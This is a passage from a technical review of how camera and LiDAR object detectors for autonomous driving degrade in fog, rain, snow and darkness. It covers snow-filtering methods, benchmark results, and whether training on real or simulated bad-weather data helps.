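| Share of snow points | Run a snow filter and divide the points it removes by all points | When the filter removes real objects or misses blown snow |
| Blocked pixels | Find the parts of the image that stay the same while the car moves | When the car's own bonnet is in view, or drops run across the lens |

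If the rear of a car returns nine points at a distance where about 90 are expected, the measure is 10%. The total number of points in a scan is much less useful. In MUSES, the total fell from about 63,000 in clear weather to 41,000 in fog, but snow scans had slightly more points than clear ones. The share of points beyond 40 metres fell from 12.7% in clear weather to 3.3% in fog and 8.6% in snow.

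Points per object also predict detection better than the amount of falling snow does. *Beyond the Snowflakes* used a statistical model to measure what affects whether a detector finds a car in WADS-3D, a version of WADS with 3D boxes. The number of points on the car and its distance together accounted for 40–50% of the influence, and snowfall for less than 3%. Cars had more points in heavier snow, likely because snow on a car scatters light back to the sensor better than smooth paint does, and because flakes close to the car are counted as part of it. A high point count therefore doesn't prove that a scan is clean.

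### How snow filters work, and what they delete by mistake

Falling flakes tend to produce isolated points, while a solid surface produces many points close together. Dynamic statistical outlier removal, or DSOR, uses this difference:

1. For each point, find a fixed number of nearest neighbours and average the distances to them.
2. Take the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of these averages over the whole scan, and compute a general limit T = μ + s·σ, where s is a setting.
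3. Adapt the limit to each point's distance R from the sensor: T(R) = r·R·T, where r is a second setting.
4. Delete the point if its average from step 1 is above T(R).

The third step matters because laser beams spread apart with distance. Suppose T is 1 metre and r is 0.05 per metre. The limit is then 25 centimetres at a distance of 5 metres and 2.5 metres at 50 metres. On a wall facing the sensor, beams 0.2 degrees apart produce points about 2 centimetres apart at 5 metres and 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so the filter keeps the wall at both distances. It deletes a snowflake 5 metres away whose neighbours are 40 centimetres from it. An older filter without the third step applies the same limit at every distance, so it either keeps nearby snow or deletes distant objects. In a test on 100 scans of heavy snow, *DSOR* reports that the new filter removed more snow than two older ones,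 especially within 20 metres, and kept most of the surroundings.

DSOR removes isolated points whether or not they are snowflakes, so it is likely to delete cables, twigs and the few points from a pedestrian mostly hidden behind a parked car. It can also keep a dense cloud of blown snow, because the points are close together.

Low-intensity outlier removal (LIOR) relies on the weak echo that most snowflakes return. Within the range where the LiDAR detects snow, the filter marks every point whose intensity is below a threshold, then counts the neighbours within a fixed radius of each marked point. Marked points with enough neighbours probably belong to a dark surface, so the filter keeps them and deletes the other marked points. The points it deletes by mistake usually belong to dark objects with few points, such as tyres, black clothing and patches of wet road. It also fails to remove bright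 flakes near the sensor.

*Beyond the Snowflakes* used DSOR to find isolated points, then LIOR to pick out the dim ones. This method classified between 0.69% and 28.34% of the points in WADS-3D scans as snow, and between 0.66% and 21.38% in CADC. Some of these points will have come from real objects. If a scan contains 3% snow and the filter removes all of it plus 1% of the other points, the measured share is almost 4%. Running the same filter on clear scans from the same road and sensor would show how much to subtract.

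Filtering scans before detection helped on WADS-3D and made almost no difference on CADC, but filtering before labelling can remove real objects from the dataset. If the filter deletes a pedestrian's last five points, the annotator has no reason to draw a box, and the pedestrian is missing from both the scan and the labels. Annotators should therefore label the unfiltered scan and use the filtered one only as an aid.

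## How much accuracy do models trained in clear weather lose?

In published tests, models trained only or almost only on clear-weather data lose anywhere from none to more than half of their score in bad weather. In one study, they did better as the snow got heavier. Much of this variation comes from the tests themselves. The clear and bad-weather scores often come from different roads, and sometimes from different sensors, so weather isn't the only cause of the gap between them.

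### Camera detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from the American dataset BDD100K. Without further training, they tested the detectors on images of fog, rain, snow and night from the Swiss dataset ACDC. The three YOLO detectors find all objects in a single pass over the image. Faster R-CNN first picks out regions that might contain an object, then classifies them. DETR uses a transformer, a network that relates every part of the image to every other part. The scores below are mAP over cars, buses, trucks and people. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.5.

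| Detector | Clear (BDD100K) | Fog (ACDC) | Rain (ACDC) | Snow (ACDC) | Night (ACDC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 60.8 | 42.5 | 46.1 | 25.6 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 66.9 | 50.5 | 51.4 | 31.6 |
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 68.8 | 51.7 | 51.6 | 31.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 60.0 | 45.2 | 47.0 | 27.8 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 27.1 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 10.4 |

The detectors lost 50–63% of their clear-weather score at night, 19–35% in rain, 16–24% in snow and at most 3% in fog. Three of the five detectors did better in fog than in clear weather, but the loss figures don't show this because the group's formula counts every gain as zero.

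The foggy images were probably easier for reasons other than the fog, as K-Radar's foggy scenes seem to be. The clear test images contain about 11 cars each and the foggy ones about 4, and crowded images tend to have more small and partly hidden cars. ACDC's annotators also left doubtful areas blank, so a car completely hidden by fog may have no label, and the detector would not be penalized for missing it.

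The losses differ widely between classes. The next table shows the change in YOLO11m's average precision relative to clear weather, with the number of labelled test objects in brackets.

| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | −1% (2,134) | −6% (7,197) | 0% (2,371) | −22% (2,000) |
| Bus | +11% (23) | −52% (200) | −58% (68) | −78% (57) |
| Truck | +4% (401) | −21% (553) | −38% (173) | −91% (22) |
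| Person | −10% (238) | −24% (1,826) | −10% (778) | −35% (829) |

mAP gives each class equal weight, so the 79 buses and trucks in the night images determine half of the night score, although they make up less than 3% of the objects. If only cars and people were counted, YOLO11m would lose 27% at night instead of 54%, and 4% in snow instead of 24%. In fog, it would lose 5% instead of gaining slightly.

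Weather does not easily explain the results for buses. A bus is bigger than a car, so falling snow is unlikely to cut the score for buses by more than half while leaving the score for cars unchanged. Swiss buses may look different from American ones. The detectors also had few buses to learn from, with 2,732 in the training images compared with 139,549 cars.

Mahin and colleagues rank the detectors by a "weather robustness index", the average score on ACDC divided by the clear-weather score. Faster R-CNN comes first with 0.80, ahead of YOLO11m with 0.75, because its clear-weather score is lower. But YOLO11m scores higher in every condition, so it would be the better choice for a car in any of this weather. DETR comes last with 0.69, but it did so badly in clear weather that the training settings probably didn't suit it, which makes its result weak evidence about transformers in general.

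### LiDAR models in real snow

Changes other than the weather confound recent LiDAR tests even more. Anand and colleagues trained the detector PV-RCNN on clear scans from either nuScenes or the German dataset KITTI, then tested it on real snow scans from the Canadian dataset CADC. It did very poorly on cars, pedestrians and trucks, but the LiDAR, the recording vehicle and the country had changed along with the weather. KITTI's LiDAR has 64 channels and CADC's has 32. The number of channels can't be the only reason for the poor results, because nuScenes also used a 32-channel LiDAR. However, the nuScenes and CADC sensors still spread their beams differently.

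For *3D Roadway Scene Object Detection with LiDARs in Snowfall Conditions*, Farhani, Rahman and colleagues (2025) drove a car with the same 32-channel LiDAR on two snowy days in February 2022 and one sunny day in May. Most of the false points from real snow lay within 10 metres of the sensor. They added similar points to a clear scan, dimmed the echoes from real objects to match, and ran a model that assigns a class to every point. The model had trouble telling a car from the snow around it.

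This example doesn't measure lost accuracy, and the model had already failed to recognise parts of the cars in the clear scan. Farhani and colleagues think it failed there mainly because it had learned from 64-channel data. They acknowledge that they couldn't check the simulation properly, because their clear and snowy recordings show different scenes.

### Adding the weather by software

Simulation can keep the scene and sensor the same while changing the weather. Researchers alter labelled clear-weather recordings to imitate fog or snow, then run the same model on both versions. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) uses this method because real bad-weather datasets come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the large training datasets, which makes the effect of weather hard to isolate.

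*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is such a benchmark for LiDAR. It contains eight kinds of damage ("corruptions"), each at three levels of severity. Three of them imitate fog, snow and a wet road using Hahner and colleagues' physical models. For fog and snow, the software weakens each object's echo and moves the point if the fog or a snowflake would return a stronger echo. For a wet road, it deletes ground points whose echoes fall below the noise.

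The other five are motion blur, missing beams, interference from other LiDARs, weak echoes from dark vehicles and a switch to a sparser sensor.

The benchmark has two scores. The corruption error compares a model's shortfall from a perfect score with that of a baseline model:

CE = Σ(1 − A) / Σ(1 − A_base)

Here A is the model's accuracy, A_base is the baseline's accuracy, and both sums run over the three severity levels. The resilience rate is the share of its own clean accuracy that the model keeps:

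RR = ΣA / (3·A_clean)

For example, PV-RCNN scored 61.3 on clean scans from Waymo's public dataset and averaged 37.3 in simulated fog, where the baseline, CenterPoint, scored 43.1. PV-RCNN's corruption error is 62.7/56.9, or 110%, so its shortfall from a perfect score of 100 in fog was 10% larger than CenterPoint's. Its resilience rate is 37.3/61.3, or 61%.

The table gives the results for all five detectors on the Waymo data. The score is a version of average precision that also accounts for whether each predicted box points the right way.

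| Detector | Clean | Fog | Snow | Wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 50.2 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 49.8 |
| SECOND | 53.4 | 32.9 | 47.2 | 53.0 |
| PV-RCNN | 61.3 | 37.3 | 60.4 | 61.3 |
| CenterPoint | 63.6 | 43.1 | 58.6 | 62.8 |
| PV-RCNN++ | 67.5 | 45.5 | 62.7 | 67.2 |

Simulated fog lowered these LiDAR detectors' scores by 32–39%, simulated snow lowered them by 1–12%, and a wet road barely changed them. For the camera detectors, fog was the mildest condition and snow was much worse. The difference is partly because fog harms LiDAR in ways that don't affect a camera. The labels probably matter too. A simulated foggy scan keeps every label from the clear scan, so a car completely hidden by the fog still counts as a miss. In a real foggy recording, that car might have no label, so failing to detect it wouldn't lower the score.

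The simulated fog also isn't very realistic. Kong and colleagues set its severity by backscatter alone and draw the extinction coefficient at random from six values between 0 and 0.06 per metre. A scan with "heavy" fog can therefore have strong backscatter and no extinction, although in real fog the same droplets cause both. The scores are useful for comparing detectors, but they don't show how much accuracy a detector loses at a particular visibility.

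The loss also depends on the dataset. CenterPoint lost about a third of its score in simulated fog on the Waymo data, but more than half in the simulated fog Li, Kong and colleagues used to compare LiDAR layouts. Kong and colleagues found that snow and motion blur harmed detectors trained on the 64-beam KITTI and Waymo data more than those trained on the sparser nuScenes data. They suggest that training on sparse scans makes a detector less sensitive to small local disturbances.

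### Simulated damage to cameras and LiDAR together

Dong and colleagues covered cameras as well as LiDAR, with 27 corruptions at five levels of severity. Four are weather effects (snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight), ten are sensor faults, three come from motion, eight change the objects themselves, and two misalign the sensors in space or time. The group tested 24 detectors. For each one, AP_cor is the average precision over all corruptions and severities, and the relative corruption error is the share of the clean score that the detector loses:

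RCE = (AP_clean − AP_cor) / AP_clean

This average depends on which corruptions it includes. The group didn't test LiDAR models on camera noise, for instance, and warns that AP_cor isn't directly comparable between different kinds of detector. A model could also have a good average and still fail in fog, which is only one of up to 27 corruptions.

Detectors that combine camera and LiDAR withstood corrupted data better than those with a single sensor, and camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable. Among the combined detectors, those less sensitive to corrupted images tended to be more sensitive to corrupted point clouds. Motion corruptions did more harm than any other group, including weather. One of these is a small error in the car's estimate of its own movement, which distorts the whole scan.

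Dong and colleagues simulated weather in LiDAR data using physical models like those in *Robo3D*, and in camera images using visual effects from an older test of image classifiers. They report that their results on simulated weather are consistent with results on real bad-weather data. A detector's ranking may well be the same in simulated and real weather, but the amount of accuracy it loses may not be.

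Better detectors can be more robust by one measure and less robust by another. Dong and colleagues found that detectors with high clean scores also scored high on damaged data. Kong and colleagues found that on nuScenes, detectors with higher clean scores kept a smaller share of those scores. The two benchmarks' findings are compatible because a detector can lose a larger share of its score and still end up ahead, as with YOLO11m and Faster R-CNN.

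### Detection that improves in heavier snow

*Beyond the Snowflakes*, by Yiming Yang and Jeremy Bos of Michigan Technological University, found that LiDAR detection improved as snowfall got heavier in two datasets of real snow. If falling snow harmed detection, performance should have dropped instead.

Yang and Bos's own dataset, WADS-3D, comes from the Upper Peninsula of Michigan, where snowfall is often extreme. It has 2,050 full-circle scans from a 64-channel Ouster LiDAR, with boxes around 30,104 cars. Other road users were too rare in the snowy scenes to include. Because the detectors use only the forward view, Yang and Bos rotated the scans to produce 4,100 forward-facing frames. The second dataset, CADC, has 7,000 frames from a 32-channel Velodyne.

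They counted the snow points in each frame with a filter that picks out isolated points with weak echoes. The counts ranged from 764 to 19,386 on WADS-3D and from 142 to 4,447 on CADC. They then sorted the frames by snow count into bins with about the same number of cars in each.

The five detectors were SECOND-IoU, Voxel R-CNN, PointPillars, PV-RCNN and Part-A2, which differ in whether they process individual points, small cubes, vertical columns or a mixture. For WADS-3D, Yang and Bos used versions trained on clear KITTI scans, which also came from a 64-channel LiDAR. For CADC, they fine-tuned the detectors on half of the frames with the falling snow filtered out, and tested them on the other half with the snow left in. Only the WADS-3D test uses models trained purely in clear weather, because the CADC training frames still contained Canadian winter streets and snow-covered cars.

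On WADS-3D, the average precision of all five detectors rose as the number of snow points increased. It also rose on CADC, though less steadily. The number of false alarms varied, but the detectors missed fewer cars in the snowier frames, which more than offset the false alarms.

Yang and Bos then removed the snow points and ran the detectors again. This raised average precision on WADS-3D by an average of 6.72%, so the flakes had been hurting detection there, but it made almost no difference on CADC. The upward trend remained in both datasets after filtering, so the flakes themselves evidently did not make the cars easier to find.

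They suggest that filtering helped only on WADS-3D because its larger number of snow points overwhelmed the detectors. This is plausible, but snow points made up a similar share of the scans in both datasets, averaging 9.0% on WADS-3D and 6.7% on CADC. Fine-tuning may also explain the difference, since the CADC detectors had adapted to their sensor and to winter roads, while the WADS-3D detectors had not.

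### What made the cars easier to find?

Yang and Bos trained a second model to predict whether a detector would find a car, using the car's distance and size, the number and average intensity of the points on it, the amount of snow, and the complexity of the scene. They used SHAP, a standard method, to measure how much each factor contributed to the predictions. On WADS-3D, the number of points and the distance together accounted for 40–50%. On CADC, the number of points alone accounted for about 55% and their average intensity for about 18%. The amount of snow contributed very little on either dataset.

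Snow could still have a large effect on detection despite this result. If snow changes the number of points on a car, and that number determines whether a detector finds the car, the method attributes most of snow's effect to the number of points. A similar analysis of fog could attribute poor detection to a shortage of points and show almost no effect of fog, even though the fog caused the shortage.

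The number of points per car rose with the amount of snow, with a correlation across the bins of 0.82 on WADS-3D and 0.73 on CADC. On WADS-3D, the correlation between snow and distance to the cars was −0.28, which was not statistically significant. Yang and Bos conclude that the cars had more points for some reason other than being closer.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The correlations compare averages for whole bins, and the published significance levels correspond to only ten bins on WADS-3D. With ten bins, a measured correlation of −0.28 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.77 to 0.42. The cars in the snowiest frames may well have been somewhat closer, and a small difference would matter because a car 10% closer returns about 23% more points.

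### Is settled snow the reason?

Yang and Bos propose three ways snow could help a detector. It could simplify the background by covering bushes and kerbs. Flakes close to a car could merge with it in the scan and make it look larger. Snow lying on the car could also return more light than smooth paint does.

Their companion experiment, *Geometric and Radiometric Enhancements of Vehicles in LiDAR Point Clouds* (2026), supports the third idea. They scanned clean and snow-covered vehicles with four LiDARs and found that snow made the vehicles bigger and increased both the number of points and their intensity.

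So settled snow can have this effect, but it is unclear whether it caused the trend in the two datasets. The analysis did not sort the cars by how much snow lay on them. The number of flakes in the air does not reliably indicate this, because it depends on how long a car has stood outside and whether someone has cleared it. Heavy snowfall may simply have coincided with streets full of parked cars close to the road.

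Comparisons with KITTI don't settle the matter either. Cars in WADS-3D are taller on average than those in KITTI, which would fit a layer of snow on the roof, but they are also narrower and less long. Their points have a lower average intensity, although settled snow should raise it. The two datasets come from different LiDARs and different countries, and the cars in WADS-3D are farther away, so the differences in size and intensity are weak evidence.

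An easy, direct test would be to scan a row of parked, snow-covered cars during a snowfall, brush half of them clean, and scan the row again from the same place. If the detector then found fewer of the cleaned cars than before but just as many of the others, settled snow would be the cause.

### Why other snow studies found losses

Simulations such as the one by Hahner and colleagues typically find that detection gets steadily worse as snowfall increases. This doesn't contradict the Michigan results. The simulations add flakes to clear scans of cars with no snow on them, so they measure only the harm from snow in the air, which the filtering test on WADS-3D also found. Real snowfall also changes the surfaces of cars and roads, and the frames with the most snow may differ from the others in traffic and distance.

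The study that reported drops of up to 50% in heavy snow is harder to interpret because it combined four datasets, including WADS and CADC, that used different LiDARs. Differences between the sensors can be mistaken for effects of the weather.

Suppose a detector finds 80% of cars with one LiDAR and 50% with a sparser one, regardless of the weather. If 90% of the light-snow scans come from the denser LiDAR and 90% of the heavy-snow scans come from the sparser one, the detector will find 77% of cars in light snow and 53% in heavy snow. The different mix of sensors causes this entire drop of almost a third, which could be mistaken for an effect of the snow.

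Combining only WADS and CADC would instead tend to understate the harm from heavy snow, because WADS has both heavier snow and more LiDAR channels than CADC. The 50% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

### What a sound comparison must hold fixed

Comparisons between clear and bad weather should use the same sensor model, position and settings, and the same glass or other cover in front of the sensor. ACDC's camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but not in clear weather, so even two drives along the same route can differ in more than the weather.

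The model should also stay the same. The Michigan study fine-tuned its detector for one dataset but not for the other, so its scores can show a trend within each dataset but can't be compared between them.

The roads and the objects on them are harder to control. Driving the same route in both kinds of weather keeps the buildings and street layout the same, but not the traffic. To account for that, researchers can compare cars that are at the same distance and equally hidden behind other vehicles, or park a few cars along the route for both drives. Where they can't repeat the route, they should at least test the model in clear weather at the new location. YOLO11m, for instance, fell from 68.2 on BDD100K to 51.7 in Swiss rain. If it had scored 60 on clear Swiss images, about half of that drop would come from the change of place and the rest from the rain.

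Comparisons of accuracy in clear and bad weather should usually not hold the number of LiDAR points on a car fixed. Fog does much of its harm by removing points, so comparing only cars with equal numbers of points would hide most of that harm. Holding the number fixed makes sense only for a narrower question, such as whether snowflakes cause detection errors even when the car returns as many points as in clear weather.

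The labels need to follow the same rule in all weather. Otherwise, the worst weather will remove the hardest objects from the test.

The number of separate drives matters more than the number of frames. A thousand frames from one drive through a snowstorm share the same streets, the same parked cars and perhaps the same ice on the sensor, so they are closer to one observation than to a thousand. K-Radar has 35,000 frames but only six foggy drives. Reporting both gains and losses by drive and by class would show whether a 50% drop comes from the weather or from a small sample, such as 22 trucks.

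## Does training on bad-weather data help?

Training on bad-weather data usually improves a model's performance in bad weather. The size of the improvement is uncertain, for the same reasons that the original drop in performance is hard to measure. A developer can add real recordings of bad weather to the training set, simulate bad weather on clear recordings, or clean the sensor data before the model uses it. Real recordings have produced the largest gains so far, but they have often come from the same dataset as the test data, which gives them an advantage unrelated to weather.

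### Real snow against simulated snow

In April 2026, Anand and colleagues compared real and simulated snow scans as training data for the LiDAR detector PV-RCNN. They trained it on sets of 4,000 frames and tested each version on real snow scans from the Canadian dataset CADC. One series used clear scans from KITTI and the other used clear scans from nuScenes. The group's ReaLiTy software added simulated snow to scans from the same two datasets. They scored each version by AP, with a required box overlap of 0.7.

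| Training frames | Cars (KITTI) | Pedestrians (KITTI) | Trucks (KITTI) | Cars (nuScenes) | Pedestrians (nuScenes) | Trucks (nuScenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 clear | 6.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 3.8 |
| 4,000 simulated snow | 28.4 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 26.4 | 24.1 | 25.8 |
| 2,000 clear, 2,000 real snow | 32.6 | 27.4 | 30.1 | 29.1 | 25.9 | 27.2 |
| 2,000 simulated snow, 2,000 real snow | 39.5 | 34.9 | 37.8 | 36.7 | 33.4 | 35.4 |
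| 4,000 real snow | 47.9 | 41.6 | 44.3 | 47.9 | 41.6 | 44.3 |

Training on clear scans alone gave very poor results. Replacing half of the KITTI scans with scans recorded in real snow raised the score for cars almost fivefold, and training only on real snow raised it further, to 47.9. Training only on simulated snow came within five points of the mixture of clear scans and real snow. Lowering the required overlap between predicted and true boxes to 0.5 raised the clear-trained KITTI model's score for cars only to 14.9, so slightly misplaced boxes explain little of its failure.

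Anand and colleagues attribute that failure to the lack of snow effects in the clear scans, but the LiDAR and the city also differed. CADC's LiDAR has half as many beams as KITTI's and, according to *Beyond the Snowflakes*, spreads them over 40 degrees vertically instead of 27, so they are on average three times as far apart. The detector therefore learned about this sensor and Canadian streets, as well as snow, from every real snow frame. Finkbeiner and colleagues' bicycle test showed how much such changes can matter.

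Adding simulated snow doesn't change KITTI's streets or beam layout, so the rise from 6.8 to 28.4 must come from the added flakes, the deleted points and the altered intensities. However, ReaLiTy learns its intensities from real CADC scans, so it also copies the CADC sensor's intensity scale. Some of the gain is probably due to adaptation to that sensor rather than to snow.

The missing control is a detector trained on 4,000 clear frames from the CADC car. CADC+, a dataset cited in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, pairs clear and snowy weather and might supply those frames. For cameras, the dataset behind *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) has a suitable design because one research car recorded four types of route in fog, rain, snow and several kinds of light.

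### How much is a simulated frame worth?

The ReaLiTy experiment also lacks a model trained only on 2,000 real snow frames, so the benefit of the other 2,000 frames is unknown. A companion paper by Anand and colleagues includes this control. Its simulated scans come from VoxelScape, a computer-generated city, and its test set is 2,500 real CADC frames. "Physics only" means that formulas alone produced the snow, and "refined" means that a neural network then adjusted the intensities to look like CADC's.

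| Training frames | Cars | Pedestrians | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 simulated, physics only | 4.1 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| 4,000 simulated, refined | 6.0 | 10.1 | 4.1 |
| 2,000 real | 29.6 | 25.4 | 21.2 |
| 2,000 real, 2,000 physics only | 30.4 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| 2,000 real, 2,000 refined | 37.7 | 33.6 | 31.2 |
| 4,000 real | 45.2 | 40.1 | 41.8 |

Adding 2,000 refined frames gave about half the benefit of adding 2,000 real ones. The physics-only frames helped with trucks but barely with cars. Their 0.8-point gain for cars is smaller than the 2.7-point difference between the two papers' scores for 4,000 real frames (47.9 and 45.2).

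The two papers report different results for training on simulated snow alone. Refined snow scored 28.4 for cars when the scans came from KITTI and 6.0 when they came from VoxelScape. KITTI's real streets may be a better starting point than VoxelScape's computer-generated ones, but clear scans from KITTI did hardly better than clear scans from VoxelScape.

Neither paper describes separating the CADC training and test frames by drive. If frames from one drive ended up in both sets, the scores for real snow are too high, and a simulated frame is worth more than half as much as a real one.

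### How the simulators differ

Physics-based simulators apply formulas for extinction and backscatter to each point of a clear-weather LiDAR scan, or Koschmieder's law to each pixel of an image. They reproduce only the effects in their formulas, which usually leave out settled snow and the way a particular LiDAR converts received power into an intensity value. A sunny photograph with simulated fog also keeps its sharp shadows, which real fog would soften.

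An adversarial simulator learns from real bad-weather scans. One network, the generator, alters clear scans, while another, the discriminator, tries to tell the results from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The real scans need no labels and can show entirely different streets. ReaLiTy adds two safeguards against invented detail. A second generator turns the snowy scan back into a clear one, and training penalises any difference from the original. Training also penalises intensities that stray from a physical estimate,

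I = ρ·cos(θ)·exp(−2bR)/R

where ρ is the reflectivity of the surface, θ is the angle between the beam and a line perpendicular to the surface, b is the extinction coefficient and R is the distance. ReaLiTy's network changes only the intensities. An older physics-based simulator called LISA decides which points move or disappear, so the cars still have no snow on their roofs.

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from data in many small steps. *Adverse Weather Conditions Augmentation of LiDAR Scenes with Latent Diffusion Models* (Matteazzi, Colling and colleagues, 2025) uses one to add snow to clear LiDAR scans. The method compresses a scan, adds some noise, and steers the model toward a snowy result as it removes the noise. The street layout survives because the noise never completely covers the original.

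The model loses fine detail, so a final step restores it. Where the generated and original distances are similar, the software uses the original point, and elsewhere it keeps whichever point is nearer to the sensor. The allowed difference grows with distance, so this step may also restore distant points that real snow would have displaced. The model does not generate intensities. Matteazzi and colleagues planned a detection test but did not report a result.

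### A comparison with the same sensor

In *WeatherGen*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested several simulators on one dataset, Seeing Through Fog, so the LiDAR stayed the same. Their own simulator is a diffusion model for fog, snow and rain. They trained it on rough simulations of bad weather, then fine-tuned it on real bad-weather scans.

For the detection test, they trained PointPillars on 3,469 clear frames and replaced 256 of these (7.4%) with generated frames they had labelled by hand. They compared the result with LISA, with Hahner and colleagues' fog and snow simulators, and with DROR, a filter that removes isolated points. The scores cover objects up to 80 metres away.

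| Treatment | Dense fog | Heavy snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 28.1 | 33.7 |
| LISA | 15.7 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Hahner fog simulator | 14.6 | 30.0 | not tested |
| Hahner snow simulator | 17.4 | 30.0 | not tested |
| WeatherGen | 17.7 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| DROR filter | 12.3 | 29.4 | not tested |

When the sensor stayed the same, simulated weather added at most three points, compared with more than 20 in the ReaLiTy experiment. WeatherGen did best in all three conditions, but it had the advantage of learning from real bad weather in the same dataset.

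The fog simulator made detection worse in fog but better in snow, while the snow simulator improved it in both. Perhaps disturbing the training scans in any way makes a detector less sensitive to noise, whether or not the disturbance resembles the test weather. The differences may also be partly chance, since Wu and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between training runs.

A camera study also found modest gains when the data came from a single dataset. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) used an image generator to turn clear images from the Swiss dataset ACDC into bad-weather ones. Training on the generated images raised the average class overlap across all ACDC conditions by 1.39 points. This closed 42% of the gap to a model trained on real images from every condition, so even real bad-weather data would have added only about 3.3 points. Labeling every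 pixel, as this study did, is not directly comparable with detecting objects, but the contrast with the CADC results is large.

### Does varied fog save data?

Mohamed and Huang published a study of Clear2Fog, their physics-based fog simulator, in May 2026. The simulator estimates the distance to each pixel with a neural network instead of LiDAR points, because LiDAR cannot measure the sky or very distant buildings, and older simulators often left those areas too clear.

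Researchers made two foggy copies of 270,000 clear daytime images from Waymo's public dataset. Visibility was 150 metres throughout one copy and varied by scene in the other, at 50, 100, 150, 200 or 300 metres. They trained the camera detector Faster R-CNN three times on each version, with different random starting conditions. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP), averaged over the three runs, on a scale of 0 to 100. The real fog images come from the Seeing Through Fog dataset.

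| Training data | Clear test | Simulated fog, 150 m | Simulated fog, mixed | Real fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 100% | 33.5 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| One density, 75% | 28.2 | 31.3 | 29.8 | not tested |
| One density, 100% | 29.3 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 6.3 |
| Mixed densities, 75% | 29.8 | 31.1 | 30.3 | not tested |
| Mixed densities, 100% | 30.8 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 5.9 |

Mohamed and Huang conclude that mixing fog densities can reduce the amount of training data by 25%. On the mixed fog test, a detector trained on 75% of the mixed data did about as well as one trained on all of the single-density data, with no statistically significant difference (p = 0.53). On the 150-metre test, it did slightly but significantly worse (p = 0.036). A second detector, YOLOX-S, showed no significant difference on either test. But with only three training runs per version, the comparisons could easily miss a real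 difference.

The saving is also less impressive than it sounds, because removing a quarter of the single-density data lowered scores in simulated fog by only 0.6 or 0.7 points. The 270,000 images come from 270 scenes, so many are nearly identical.

Training on simulated fog improved detection in simulated fog by five to six points, but in real fog both fog-trained models did slightly worse than the clear-trained one, and all three scored below 7. A model trained on about 800 real foggy images from Seeing Through Fog scored 25.5 on a held-out part of that dataset. As with CADC, the model also learned about the camera and the roads from those images.

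Simulated fog that looked more realistic to people wasn't more useful for training. In 440 comparisons, 22 volunteers judged Clear2Fog's images more realistic than those of Multifog KITTI, an older simulated dataset, 93% of the time. But when both used the same distance estimates, Clear2Fog was no better at preparing models to detect objects in real fog.

### When simulated fog makes a model worse

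Simulated data can also be used to pretrain a model before fine-tuning it on a small real dataset. Mohamed and Huang took the models trained on simulated fog and fine-tuned them on the roughly 800 real images. With ordinary settings, these models performed worse than a model that had not been trained on simulated fog. Researchers call it negative transfer when earlier training on other data lowers the final score.

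One likely reason is that the network has learned to rely on features of the simulated images, such as overly uniform fog or errors in the estimated distances. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, and a few hundred real images may not be enough to undo this reliance. Mohamed and Huang therefore tried raising the learning rate, which controls the size of the steps.

| Earlier training | Ordinary learning rate | Ten times higher |
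|---|---|---|
| None (real fog only) | 25.5 | not reported |
| Clear2Fog, one density | 24.5 | 25.7 |
| Clear2Fog, mixed densities | 24.9 | 26.1 |
| Multifog KITTI | 23.6 | 26.7 |

At the higher learning rate, all three models did better than the one trained only on real fog. The largest gain, 1.17 mAP points on a 100-point scale, came from Multifog KITTI, which has only 7,481 images. Clear2Fog gained at most 0.57 points, despite having 270,000 images. A learning rate 20 times the ordinary one lowered the scores again, and training broke down at 50 times or more.

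Even the gain of 1.17 points may overstate the benefit. The test set has only about 170 images, and Mohamed and Huang also used it to compare learning rates, which favours whichever rate happens to suit those images. The model trained only on real fog apparently kept the ordinary rate and might have improved with a higher one too. In a related experiment with foggy versions of KITTI, earlier training raised the average score by up to 2.3 points, but scores from runs with identical settings had standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.4 points.

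It is also unclear whether the simulated fog caused the negative transfer, because the experiment doesn't include a model trained on clear Waymo images and then fine-tuned on real fog. If that model also did worse, the cause would be the American streets or Waymo's cameras.

### Does bad-weather training cost accuracy in clear weather?

How much worse a model performs in clear weather after training on bad-weather data depends mostly on whether the training set still contains clear images. In the Clear2Fog study, every training image had fog. In clear weather, Faster R-CNN lost 8% of its score after training on mixed fog densities and 13% after training on a single density, while YOLOX-S lost about 9% in both cases.

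Fine-tuning on bad weather alone can do much more damage. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*, Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker (2025) trained a camera model on Cityscapes, a clear-weather dataset, and then on ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night images. The table shows the model's average class overlap on both datasets.

| Training | Cityscapes (clear) | ACDC (bad conditions) |
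|---|---|---|
| Only the dataset used for the test | 61.5 | 59.5 |
| Cityscapes, then ACDC | 41.6 | 61.8 |
| Cityscapes, then ACDC with generated clear images | 29.9 | 59.7 |
| Both together | 62.0 | 61.4 |

The model lost almost a third of its clear-weather score when it was trained on the two datasets one after the other. Training on both together avoided this loss and lowered the ACDC score by only 0.4 points. Using generated street images in place of the real clear ones made the forgetting worse. A developer who adds bad-weather data should therefore keep the original clear recordings and train on everything together, if storage and computing time allow.

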